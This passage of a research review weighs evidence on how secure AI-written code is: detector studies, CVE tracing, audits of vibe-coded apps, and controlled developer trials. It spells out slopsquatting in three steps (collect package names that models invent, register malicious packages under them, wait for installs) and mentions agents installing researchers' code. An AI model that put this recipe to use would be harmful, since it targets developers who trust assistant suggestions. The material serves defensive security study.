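Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, tried to include unlabelled AI code. They ran an AI-code detector on changes made between 2022 and mid-2025 in the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, and on more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. They then estimated whether AI or a person had written each vulnerable piece of code, and which had written the fix.

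Their detector combines five existing programs built to recognise AI-written prose. It checks the most cautious program's score first and labels the file AI-written if that score is above 0.9. Otherwise, it averages all five scores, giving the cautious program double weight, and labels the file AI-written if the average is at least 0.53.

Wang and colleagues tested the detector on about 40,000 human-written files from 2008 to 2010, before language models could write code, and the same number written by 11 models. They used 30% of these files to choose and combine the five programs, but did not train the detector on any of them. On the remaining 70%, the detector was right 71.8% of the time.

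Depending on the programming language, it labelled between 25% (Java) and 45% (TypeScript) of the files in the 1,000 repositories as AI-written. It attributed more than 75% of the vulnerabilities to people. The rest were about as severe, with a median score of 7.0 on the standard ten-point scale, compared with 7.1 for the human ones, but were more often open to attack over a network (86.8% against 80.8%).

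The detector attributed especially high shares of two flaw types to AI, 50.7% of CWE-1236 cases and 43.1% of CWE-916 cases. Wang and colleagues describe CWE-916 as the use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm, but that is the official name of CWE-327. On MITRE's list, CWE-916 is a password hash that takes too little effort to compute, as in the MD5 example at the start of this report. They also describe CWE-1236 as incorrectly escaped output, but MITRE's entry covers only text in a data file that a spreadsheet program would run as a formula. If the CWE numbers are right and only the names are wrong, the 43.1% refers to weak password hashing.

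### Why the detector's results are doubtful

The detector often mistakes human code for AI code. Its published precision (71.6%) and recall (72.2%) imply that it labelled about 29% of the human-written files in the test as AI-written. The table shows what would happen at the same error rate in real projects.

| True share of AI-written files | Share labelled AI-written | Labels that are correct |
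|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29% | 0% |
| 10% | 33% | 22% |
| 30% | 42% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 72% |

A result of 25% for Java is therefore what one might expect if AI had written no Java. The 45% for TypeScript looks more like real AI use, but the test could not include human-written TypeScript from 2008 to 2010, because Microsoft only released the language in 2012. Programmers' habits have also changed since 2010, and many now use tools that format code automatically. If this makes their code look more like AI output, the error rate on recent human code could be well above 29%.

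The detector also attributed about a quarter of the vulnerabilities introduced in early 2022 to AI, when Copilot was still in a limited preview and ChatGPT had not been released. Wang and colleagues put AI's overall contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, which they interpret as rapid early adoption. False positives are a much more likely explanation. Even at the end of 2024, a different classifier, mentioned earlier, put AI's share of new Python functions by US contributors at only about 30%.

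The detector labelled 34% of core program files as AI-written but attributed less than 25% of vulnerabilities to AI. If the labels were correct, AI-written files would be at least a third less likely than human-written ones to contain a known vulnerability, so the labels would not show that AI code is especially vulnerable.

That comparison is also unreliable. A vulnerability published in 2024 may be in code written in 2015, which lowers AI's share of vulnerabilities regardless of the quality of its code. The figures cover different sets of projects, too. Still, they provide no evidence that AI code is over-represented among vulnerabilities in general.

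The result for password hashing is more interesting, because 43.1% is far above the average for all vulnerabilities. Assistants may well choose weak hashes more often than people do. Password code may also be so short and standardised that the detector classifies it as AI output whoever wrote it. Wang and colleagues could test this second explanation by running the detector on password code from the 2008–2010 collection. They should also report how many cases each percentage is based on, since a rare flaw type such as CWE-1236 may have very few.

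The programming language could explain the difference in network exposure. The detector labelled more TypeScript and C# files as AI-written than C files. Programmers often use TypeScript and C# for web applications, while C is common in software that runs locally. Comparing vulnerabilities within each language would show whether any difference remains.

Wang and colleagues also say in their abstract that nearly identical insecure templates recur across unrelated projects, and they attribute this recurrence to shared models. This would be direct evidence that AI spreads insecure patterns, but the paper contains no count or example of such templates.

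### Tracing a CVE to the commit that caused it

Researchers at Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) start from known vulnerabilities instead. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public list of vulnerabilities that they have linked to AI-written code. According to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, nobody was tracking these before. The process has four main steps:

1. Collect advisories from public databases and find the commit that fixed each flaw.
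2. Use `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find out where the faulty lines came from.
3. Check those commits for the labels of about 40 AI tools.
4. Have a language model study the flaw and judge whether the labelled commit helped cause it.

The final step matters because the commit that last changed a line may not have introduced the flaw. An agent might only have reformatted code that a person wrote years earlier. In Vibe Security Radar's documentation, the researchers estimate that their initial screening is right about 80% of the time. Another model with access to the affected project's history then investigates the remaining cases. The researchers warn that the radar may still contain errors.

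By March 24, 2026, the date of SSLab's latest published count, the list had 78 vulnerabilities from 46,831 advisories, 43 of them of high or critical severity. A typical example is in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can receive files through a messaging service. OpenClaw built the path for saving a file directly from a value supplied by the service, so an attacker who controlled that value could make it write files outside the intended folder.

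The requirement for a fix is useful because fake records have also entered the CVE system, and an invented flaw is unlikely to have a real fix to trace. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that AI had invented 54 of 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository, and that the fake records still reached the US government's vulnerability database.

### How many cases the list misses

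The 78 confirmed cases are 0.17% of the 46,831 advisories, but that percentage isn't AI's share of vulnerabilities. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register that the confirmed cases are a lower bound (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*). The other advisories include AI-written code that the researchers could not identify.

Only 24% of the advisories had a known fix, so the rest could not be traced. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the advisories with a known fix. If AI-written code accounted for the same share of the others, the total would be about 325, roughly four times the published count.

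This estimate still leaves out unlabelled AI code. Zhao gives the example of OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and seems to be largely AI-written. Someone has removed most of the labels, so SSLab could confirm only about 20 cases. If AI wrote all the flawed code in OpenClaw, the true number would be about 15 times the confirmed one.

OpenClaw is too unusual to provide a multiplier for other projects. It also had a large effect on the total, accounting for about 20 of the 74 cases on the list at the time. Researchers could get a better estimate from projects whose developers kept private records of their AI use, by comparing those records with the public labels to see how many cases the labels miss.

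### A rising count is not a rising rate

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that new AI-linked CVEs rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. The increase matters to anyone who has to repair the software, but it does not show that AI-written code became more dangerous.

Calculating the rate of flaws would require dividing the number of flaws by the amount of AI-written code, which was also growing fast. In GitGuardian's data, commits labelled as Claude Code's grew from almost none to over two million a month during 2025. If the amount of labelled code in use grew tenfold while the number of CVEs linked to it grew sixfold, the rate per line would have fallen by about 40%.

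People were also finding more vulnerabilities of every kind. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 reviewed advisories on GitHub between January and late September 2026, compared with about 3,400 to 3,700 in each of the previous three years. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly CVE disclosures doubled in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes part of the increase to AI, which it found was measurably changing the pace of discovery. Better bug-finding raises the number of known flaws in AI-written code even if the code stays the same.

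A flaw appears on the list only after someone finds it, fixes it and publishes an advisory, so code written in early 2026 had barely begun to add to the count by March. Because of this delay, the number of AI-linked CVEs could keep rising for years after assistants start writing safer code.

A useful study would compare flaws per line in AI-written and human-written code of the same age, ideally in the same projects. SSLab's list could supply some of the flaws in AI-written code, but the researchers would also have to trace flaws in human-written code and measure how much code AI and humans each wrote.

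### AI-written fixes

AI coding assistants also repair vulnerabilities. After excluding people named Devin, Segal and colleagues were left with 469 advisories that cited a commit with signs of AI use. In 448 of them, the commit credited an AI tool or stated that AI had helped. In the other 21, the only evidence was that the commit added settings or instructions for a coding agent, which does not show that an agent worked on the fix.

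| Advisories published in | With signs of AI use in a cited commit | Share of all reviewed advisories |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 0.05% |
| 2025 | 36 | 1.0% |
| 2026, to September 23 | 431 | 4.1% |

The share reached 6% to 10% in the last three months. Unlike SSLab's monthly count, this figure accounts for the growing number of advisories, so it shows that visible AI involvement became more common. More consistent labelling could explain some of the increase. The true share is probably higher, since many advisories don't cite a commit and many AI-assisted commits have no label.

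The six-to-one ratio of these 469 advisories to SSLab's 78 doesn't measure how many flaws AI fixes for each one it causes. A fix published in 2026 was usually written recently, when AI tools were common, while the flaw may be much older. The cited commit may also be a test or a release note instead of the fix itself.

The vulnerabilities with AI-labelled fixes were about as severe as others published in the same months. A larger share let an attacker make a server send requests to an address the attacker chooses (11.1% against 5.4%), and a smaller share were cross-site scripting (3.8% against 7.6%). Segal and colleagues think this may reflect which projects adopted agents early. They also stress that their study does not measure the security of code written by agents.

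Wang and colleagues compared AI's share of vulnerability fixes with its share of introduced vulnerabilities, but their results contradict each other. In every programming language, their detector attributed to AI a larger share of introduced vulnerabilities than of fixes. Their analysis over time shows the opposite for most of the period, with AI's share of fixes 3 to 5 percentage points higher throughout 2022. They do not explain why the two results differ.

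### Security problems that AI commits add and remove

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 AI-labeled commits from 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars, covering Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. They scanned the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files before and after each commit to see which problems it had added or removed.

The commits added 22,687 security problems, about 1.5 for every one they removed. Only 1.7% of the commits added any. In one of these, Copilot's code for a Microsoft project inserted a table name directly into a database query, as in the SQL injection example at the start of this report. A maintainer replaced the code several weeks later.

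Most of the other findings are less clear-cut. In 38% of them, the scanner flagged code that builds a file path from a variable, which by itself is only a security smell. Liu and colleagues checked 99 findings by hand and judged 86% to be real problems. But almost 90% of all their findings concerned maintainability, so a random sample this small is weak evidence of how accurate the security findings are.

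The ratio of 1.5 is hard to interpret without a human baseline. Projects usually grow, and a commit that adds a feature has more opportunities to create problems than to remove them, so people's commits might have the same ratio or a worse one. The assistants' commits removed slightly more maintainability problems than they added, which suggests that assistants are better at tidying code than at securing it, but this could be true of people as well.

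Liu and colleagues also tracked the problems over time, and 22.7% of those they could follow were still in the latest version of the project. They did not publish a separate figure for security problems.

| Age of the problem | Still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

The share of problems that remain is roughly the same in the older and newer groups, which suggests that developers remove most problems soon or not at all. If they removed problems at a steady rate, fewer of the old ones would remain. However, the groups come from different periods and may involve different tools and projects. A problem also counts as removed if someone deleted or rewrote the file for another reason, so these figures do not measure how often anyone noticed a problem.

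Liu and colleagues did not compare AI commits with human ones because unlabelled AI code would contaminate the human sample. Using older commits could avoid this problem. Horikawa and colleagues collected 2.5 million human commits from the 15 months before Copilot's preview in June 2021, in 1,224 repositories that they also followed into 2026. Running the same before-and-after scan on those commits would show whether people also added about 1.5 security problems for each one they removed.

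## The same flaw in many projects

A flaw is more attractive to attackers when many projects share it, but a list of vulnerabilities does not show how many projects share each one. Suppose 1,000 small websites each have a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw, so about 50 of them do. An attacker spends $1,000 working out how to exploit a flaw, and the data from one website sells for $100. If the 50 flaws are all different, none is worth exploiting, but if they are identical, the attacker can spend the $1,000 once and sell the data from all 50 websites for about $5,000.

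AI coding assistants could make identical flaws more common because many people use the same few models. Wang and colleagues mention recurring templates but did not count them, so the best evidence comes from invented package names, reused secrets and applications built on the same platform.

Flaws can also spread widely without AI. The Stack Overflow snippet that accepts any certificate did, and a flaw in a popular library (code that many programs install and reuse) can affect even more projects. But a library's maintainers can publish a corrected version, and scanners can find the projects that need it because each project lists the libraries it uses. Pasted snippets and generated code have no such link to their source. Generated copies may be even harder to find than pasted ones, since a model can name and arrange things differently each time. Correcting the model changes only the code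 it writes afterward.

### Package names that models invent

Developers install most libraries by name, as packages from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes refer to packages that do not exist, a mistake called package hallucination. An attacker can exploit it in three steps:

1. Ask a model many ordinary programming questions and note the package names that are missing from the registry.
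2. Register a malicious package under one of those names.
3. Wait for the model to suggest the name to someone else, whose computer may run the attacker's code as soon as they install the package.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) notes that anyone with an email address can register a name and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. The attack is usually called slopsquatting, a term that *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces to a conversation in April 2025.

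*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of invented packages. It collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models. The models named 2.23 million packages, 19.7% of which did not exist. That average mostly reflects the 13 open models, whose rate was 21.7%. The rate for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, was 5.2%.

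An invented name is most useful to an attacker if the model keeps producing it. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and did not come back at all for 39%.

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of their answers contained an invented name. These figures come from a November 2026 revision, which lowered the earlier rates by about a fifth, partly because the first versions had counted some correct code as wrong.

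The newer rates are close to those of the commercial models in 2024, but the two studies collected package names differently, so the comparison does not clearly show whether models have improved. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking each model which packages a task or piece of code required. Churilov took names from the install commands and import statements in the models' answers. Churilov did not test agents that can look up packages before suggesting them.

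The five models invented 2,282 different package names, and only 104 of them (4.6%) came from all five. But those 104 names account for 42% of all mentions of nonexistent packages, as calculated from Churilov's counts. A malicious package with one of these names could reach users of all five models, which come from four companies.

### Has anyone used these names in an attack?

Of the 2,282 names, 25 were registered as packages within about six months, and one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers sometimes register a name to keep attackers from using it. The study also has no comparison group of plausible names that no model had suggested, so some of the registrations may have nothing to do with AI.

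The models suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the tests, even though the registries had already removed it.

The best-documented case is `react-codeshift`, a hallucinated package name that seems to blend two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen reports finding the name in 237 GitHub repositories. He registered it in January 2026 before an attacker could, and nobody was harmed. After an initial burst of automated downloads, the package still got one to four a day, which Eriksen attributes to AI agents following the instructions in those repositories.

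All 237 copies come from one commit in October 2025, which added 47 AI-written skills for agents. Almost all were forks, which are copies of a whole repository. A model apparently invented the name once and people spread it, so this case is more like the Stack Overflow snippet than like a model giving thousands of people the same bad answer.

Eriksen's employer, the security company Aikido, also describes a malicious npm package called `unused-imports`, which still had 233 downloads a week in early February. In *Slopsquatting*, Aikido says that such names fit the pattern of the attack but that it cannot prove what the attackers intended.

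Researchers have shown that the attack can work. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a demonstration in which they used invented names to run their own code through popular assistants. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that agents inside corporate networks also installed code from researchers who had found unclaimed names in documentation on 120 web domains. None of these demonstrations or the earlier cases involved an identified victim of a criminal attack.

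### Secrets that models reuse

Models also repeat themselves when they make up passwords and keys. For Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher had several models write 20,656 web applications and found the string `supersecretkey` in 1,182 of them (5.7%). Each model also had its own favourites. GPT-5's most common choice for signing login tokens was `supersecretjwt`:

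```yaml
environment:
  JWT_SECRET: supersecretjwt
```

When a user logs in, many websites send the browser a signed token that identifies the user and lists their permissions. Anyone who knows the signing key can forge a token that grants administrator access, and the website will accept it. An attacker with a short list of the keys the models produce most often could try them all on every website that uses such tokens.

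The researcher generated these applications for the test, so the 5.7% does not measure how many running websites have a guessable key. Some owners would replace the key before release. The test also had no human baseline, and programmers write `supersecretkey` too. Invicti believes the models learned such strings from people's code, which is plausible, but it did not test this.

Invicti benefits from this finding because it sells a security scanner and has added these secrets to it. But the company also reports that SQL injection was rarer than expected and that most of the serious scanner warnings it checked were false alarms, which makes its report more credible.

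Passwords that look random can be just as predictable. Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. The model gave the same 16-character password 18 times.

Such passwords seem to be rare in public code. GitGuardian's *The Bot Fingerprint* checked 34 million passwords that appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. It classified 28,000 (0.08%) as model-generated and concluded that the problem is not widespread. That number could be too high, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one human password in 1,200 would flag about 28,000 even if none were model-generated. But GitGuardian looked for random-looking passwords, so its method would probably miss strings like `supersecretkey`.

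### An audit of 200 vibe-coded applications

Vibe-coded applications are a good place to look for shared flaws because AI writes the code and makes most of the design decisions. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), Deng, Fan and Meng started with 74,800 GitHub repositories that had traces of Claude Code or Lovable, a platform that builds web applications from written descriptions. They kept the 9,041 that appeared to be real applications, began with an AI commit and had at least 90% of their commits and lines written by AI. Of these, 984 were web applications that anyone could visit, and they audited a random sample of 200.

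Two AI agents examined each application's code, each using two different sets of security instructions, and produced 11,150 reports in total. After duplicates were removed, another agent tried to show that each flaw was exploitable. Two of the researchers then reviewed the remaining cases and kept only those that both considered exploitable. This left 1,186 flaws in 182 of the 200 applications (91%). The researchers rated about two thirds of them as high or critical in severity.

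| Most common types | Flaws | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 64% |
| Injection | 199 | 54% |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 51.5% |
| Cryptographic failures | 112 | 36.5% |

Broken access control means that users can see or do things they should not be able to, such as opening another customer's order. In one authentication failure, the agent wrote code that logged in anyone who gave a registered email address. It left a note to add a password check later, but nobody added the check before release.

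Deng and colleagues attribute 55.5% of the flaws to agents failing to apply security rules that users had not stated, such as checking permissions on the server. They inferred the causes from the code, its comments and its history because they did not have the users' full conversations with the agents.

The study has no human baseline, so the 91% is not evidence that vibe-coded applications are worse than others. Four AI audits per application are much more thorough than an ordinary scan and might find flaws in most small websites that people built in a hurry. The count depends heavily on the method. The security company Escape checked more than 5,600 vibe-coded applications, mainly from the outside, and reported over 2,000 vulnerabilities, according to AppSec Adventures' *How Researchers Uncovered Vulnerabilities in Vibe-Coded Apps* (2025). That is about 0.4 per application, compared with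 5.9 in the audit by Deng and colleagues.

The audit also counts types of flaw, and the same attack may not work on two applications that share a type. One may reveal orders to anyone who changes a number in the web address, while another may let any user delete accounts. An attacker would have to study each application separately.

### Missing database rules in Lovable's applications

Lovable provides a clearer example of one attack that works on many projects. In its applications, the visitor's browser often sends requests straight to the database, using a key that every visitor receives. This is only safe if the database has rules about which rows each visitor can read or change, a feature called row-level security. The following made-up rule lets users read only their own orders:

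```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  FOR SELECT USING (user_id = auth.uid());
```

The application works just as well for honest visitors without these lines, so ordinary testing would not reveal the problem. But anyone can copy the key from the web page and use it to request the whole table from the database.

Palmer (2025) reports in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that Lovable applications often lacked adequate rules. A scan of 1,645 projects found 303 exposed database addresses in 170 of them (10.3%). The other projects did not show the flaw, so Lovable did not produce it every time, but an attacker could use almost the same request on all 170 that did. These 170 projects share a single CVE, so a count of CVEs would record them as one vulnerability.

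According to the CVE record, reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2025-48757*, Lovable disputes the finding because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Customers may be responsible, but many of them use Lovable because they can't program, and they may not know that the rules exist. The original advisory, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), lists all versions as vulnerable and none as fixed.

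### Correcting a mistake everywhere at once

A shared model or platform can also spread an improvement. If a company makes its assistant choose secure settings by default, every user benefits, including those who have never heard of row-level security. Getting millions of programmers to change the same habit would take much longer.

Deng and colleagues tested how much a better default could help. They chose 70 flaws from their audit and restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared. An agent then did the same task again, three times for each setup. The standard setup used GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model.

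| Setup | Runs that reproduced the flaw |
|---|---|
| Standard | 25.7% |
| With added security instructions for the agent | 11.9% |
| With a request for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
| With a more detailed technical prompt | 45.7% |
| With a weaker model | 39.5% |
| With a stronger model | 26.2% |

A platform could build the added instructions into every project, which might prevent about half of such flaws. But the researchers checked only whether the original flaw returned, so the agent may have introduced others. The stronger model did no better than the standard one, which suggests waiting for better models may not be enough.

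Looking up real packages similarly reduced the share of invented names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. With retrieved reference information, the share fell to 11.5%.

Checking that a package exists is not enough, because an attacker may already have registered the name. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the names their detector flagged already belonged to PyPI packages, mostly low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

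Evidence from products in use is weaker. Irregular found that Claude Code usually made up passwords itself with Opus 4.5 but usually ran a secure password generator with Opus 4.6. However, asking the agent to "suggest" a password instead of "generate" one brought back the old behaviour. The fall in Claude Code's secret leaks in late 2025 may be a larger example of improvement, but its cause is uncertain.

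These corrections don't fix code that people have already published. Invented package names are an exception, because every copy depends on the same registry. When Eriksen registered `react-codeshift`, all 237 repositories became safe from that attack without anyone editing them. PyPI can also block names. Its existing rules left only 41 of the more than 100 PyPI names on Churilov's original list open to registration.

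Trail of Bits' *Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster* (2024) proposed that cloud providers similarly reject the hardcoded passwords that AI tools commonly suggest. This approach would not help with a missing permission check in a program that runs on its owner's server, because no outside service can correct it.

### Do the flaws return to training data?

Generated flaws could last longer if later models are trained on them. For example, a model could generate code with a made-up package name, people could publish that code, and a later model trained on it could suggest the same package. Each step is plausible, but none of the studies above measured how often the whole cycle occurs or whether it makes later models less secure.

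The case of `react-codeshift` shows that an invented name can enter public code and be copied widely, but not that any model learned the name from those copies. AI companies often filter out duplicate files from their training data, which would remove many of the 237 copies because they were unedited forks.

Invicti may have accidentally created another way for the flaw to spread. It published all 20,656 of its generated applications, including the 1,182 that contain `supersecretkey`, so that other researchers could study them. A company that collects public code to train a model could include these applications without knowing they are examples of what to avoid.

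Researchers could measure the effect by training two copies of a small model on the same public code, then comparing how often each produces known insecure patterns. They would remove files labelled as AI-written from the first copy's training data and an equal amount of other code from the second's. Unlabelled AI code would remain in both sets, so the experiment would probably underestimate the effect. A cheaper test would track a few harmless invented names that have appeared in public code since a known date, and check whether models trained after that date suggest them more often than earlier models do.

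## Trials of developers with and without an assistant

If an assistant suggests MD5 for storing passwords and the developer replaces it with Argon2, the flaw never reaches the finished program. A controlled trial can capture this because researchers examine the code after a person has accepted, changed or rejected the suggestions. They also decide at random who gets the assistant, so the groups should differ in skill and experience only by chance. The comparisons of commits and pull requests could not rule out systematic differences. The drawback of trials is that volunteers do small tasks in a short time, and nobody has to use or maintain the code afterwards.

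### Five security tasks

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people two hours to do five short programming tasks. Two thirds of the participants were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. Everyone could search the web, and 33 could also question an AI assistant in a separate window. The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. The researchers checked every solution by hand.

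| Secure solutions | With assistant (33 people) | Without (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to an SQL table (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The difference was clearest in the encryption task, where 17 of the 33 people with the assistant wrote insecure code, compared with 2 of the 14 without it (p = 0.017). Those with the assistant were also more likely to use trivial ciphers, such as swapping each letter for another. In the signing task, the assistant's code often used a library whose own documentation includes a warning that it is insecure.

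The SQL result is less certain than it looks because the paper gives two different figures for the control group. According to the text, 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the control group wrote code open to SQL injection, a significant difference (p = 0.041). But the detailed results put the control group at 21%, or three people instead of one, and the difference would then not be significant (p is about 0.3).

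The abstract says that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". The paper's main statistical model, which adjusts for security training, student status and years of programming, doesn't support a claim that strong. Across all five tasks, the odds of a secure solution were about half as high with the assistant (an odds ratio of 0.53), but the 95% interval of 0.28 to 1.02 includes 1, which would mean no difference (p = 0.056). The difference isn't significant on any single task after the researchers' correction for multiple tests. The trial is reasonable evidence that this assistant made code less secure, mainly in cryptography, but another trial of the same size could easily have missed the effect.

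### Confidence, copying and prompt editing

The trial's best-known finding is that, on every task, people with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, those with the assistant also rated its security much higher on average (3.5, against 2.0), but only two people without the assistant had insecure encryption code, so this comparison is weak evidence.

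Perry and colleagues also found that people who wrote secure code trusted the assistant less. In the file task, trust ratings averaged 1.5 among people with secure solutions and 4.0 among people with insecure ones. The gap was larger in the signing task, but only one person with the assistant solved that task securely. People who know about security probably trust an assistant less and also write safer code, so these ratings do not show that distrust improved anyone's work.

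The same caution applies to comparisons of how people used the assistant. For SQL, participants without security experience copied 25% of its outputs, while those with experience copied 7%. Encryption code was insecure in 20% of cases when people changed the assistant's temperature, a setting that controls how varied its answers are, and in 70% when they didn't. The setting itself may affect security, but people who adjust settings may also be more careful in general.

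Of the secure solutions, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had suggested. This is partly to be expected, because someone who receives only insecure suggestions has to change them to produce a secure answer. Many participants also pasted the assistant's output into their next prompt, though this was less common among prompts that led to secure solutions. Pasting the output back could repeat an early mistake, just as unsafe code already in the file led Copilot to write more unsafe code. Only 1% of prompts mentioned security.

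### A shopping list in C

A few months earlier, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, had found little or no harm. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list program in C. The program stored the items in a linked list, where each item contains the memory address of the next. Half the students had an assistant that suggested code as they typed, like the early Copilot. It used code-cushman-001, another early OpenAI model.

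Three of the researchers read all the code together, without knowing who had written it, and counted flaws per line. The assisted students had fewer severe flaws per line, by as much as 22% in functions that passed the basic tests. The researchers could rule out an increase of more than 10% for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but the result for functions that passed the tests narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.06).

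The 10% was the largest increase in security bugs that Sandoval and colleagues were willing to tolerate, not the increase they measured. People often misread it. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), for example, gives the result as 10% more security bugs.

The comparison again depends on the unit. Adding up the results for each function gives 306 severe flaws in the control group's 169 functions that compiled (1.8 per function) and 443 in the assisted group's 226 (2.0 per function). The paper's own totals differ a little and do not match its rows. The assisted students had slightly fewer flaws per line but slightly more per function. They had about 45% more in total, mostly because they finished more functions.

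The researchers also traced the origin of 564 flaws in the assisted students' code. The students had written 63% of them, and 36% came from suggestions, which the students had often edited. The students had written 60% of the code, so their own lines were about as likely to contain a flaw as the suggested ones.

One flaw shows how people and assistants can pick up mistakes from each other. A safe program copies an item's name into the list. Many students stored only the name's memory address, which causes trouble if the program later reuses that memory. In 17 of the 24 files with this flaw, it first appeared in the assistant's suggestion. In five of the other seven, the student made the mistake first and the assistant then suggested it too.

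### Why the two trials disagree

| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 47, mostly students | 58, nearly all students |
| Tasks | Five, mostly in Python and JavaScript | One program in C |
| Assistant | Answers on request | Suggestions while typing |
| Time allowed | Two hours | Two weeks |
| Measure | Share of secure solutions | Flaws per line |
| Smallest effect likely to be detected | Odds of a secure solution down about 60% | Flaws per line up or down about 55% |

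The last row is a rough calculation from the published results, using the usual 80% chance of detection. Neither trial was likely to detect a 30% change, so their results may not conflict. The results of *Lost at C* are compatible with anything from about 60% fewer severe flaws per line to about 15% more.

The tasks probably explain most of the remaining difference. In cryptography, a single choice of library or cipher can decide whether the solution is secure, and the assistant often made an insecure choice. Memory flaws in C can occur on almost any line, and students without the assistant also introduced many of them. Perry and colleagues' trial also found no clear harm on its one C task.

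Both models are now several generations old, so the flaw rates in these trials are weak evidence about the assistants of late 2026. The trials are still useful evidence of how people treat suggestions.

### Professionals with newer assistants

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with 159 people, most of them freelance or company developers. Participants built the login and link-saving parts of a small website in Python, using no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security and checked the 138 working submissions for five flaws.

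| Submissions with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

(In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site where the visitor is logged in.)

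On average, developers avoided 1.8 of the five flaws without AI, 2.1 with free Gemini and 2.3 with paid Gemini. Jost and colleagues report no significant difference, which is correct for the overall score, but that score combines flaws that Gemini seems to have reduced with flaws that nearly everyone had. On password storage alone, the two Gemini groups combined did better than the group without AI, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.006, or 0.03 after allowing for the five flaws). This is a notable change from 2021, when Copilot did very badly on the same task.

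The researchers could not watch the trial's participants, so people in the group without AI may have used it secretly, which would hide some of its effect. The researchers also dropped submissions that did not work, including 12 from the free Gemini group but only three from the paid one. If those 12 came from weaker developers, removing them made free Gemini look better.

The trial also provides little evidence that assistants make people overconfident. Developers rated the security of their own work at 5.2 out of 7 without AI and 5.4 to 5.5 with it. All three groups were far too confident, since the typical submission had about three of the five flaws.

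*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 44 professional Java developers. Each did one task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without it. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection and to connect a program to a user's Gmail account through OAuth.

Copilot helped developers write working code. In the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers succeeded with it, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But no solution to either task was fully secure. In the connection task, 19 developers without Copilot and 18 with it either chose an outdated version of the encryption protocol or did not specify a version. Two without Copilot and one with it made the program accept any certificate, the same flaw as in the widely copied Stack Overflow snippet. In the Gmail task, developers in both groups hardcoded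 the application's secret or stored it in an unencrypted file.

"Fully secure" was a very demanding standard. For instance, nobody in either group checked that the certificate matched the server's name. Because everyone made this mistake even without an assistant, the trial could not show whether Copilot makes it more common. The result suggests that Copilot did not solve these problems, but it is weaker evidence that Copilot had no effect on them.

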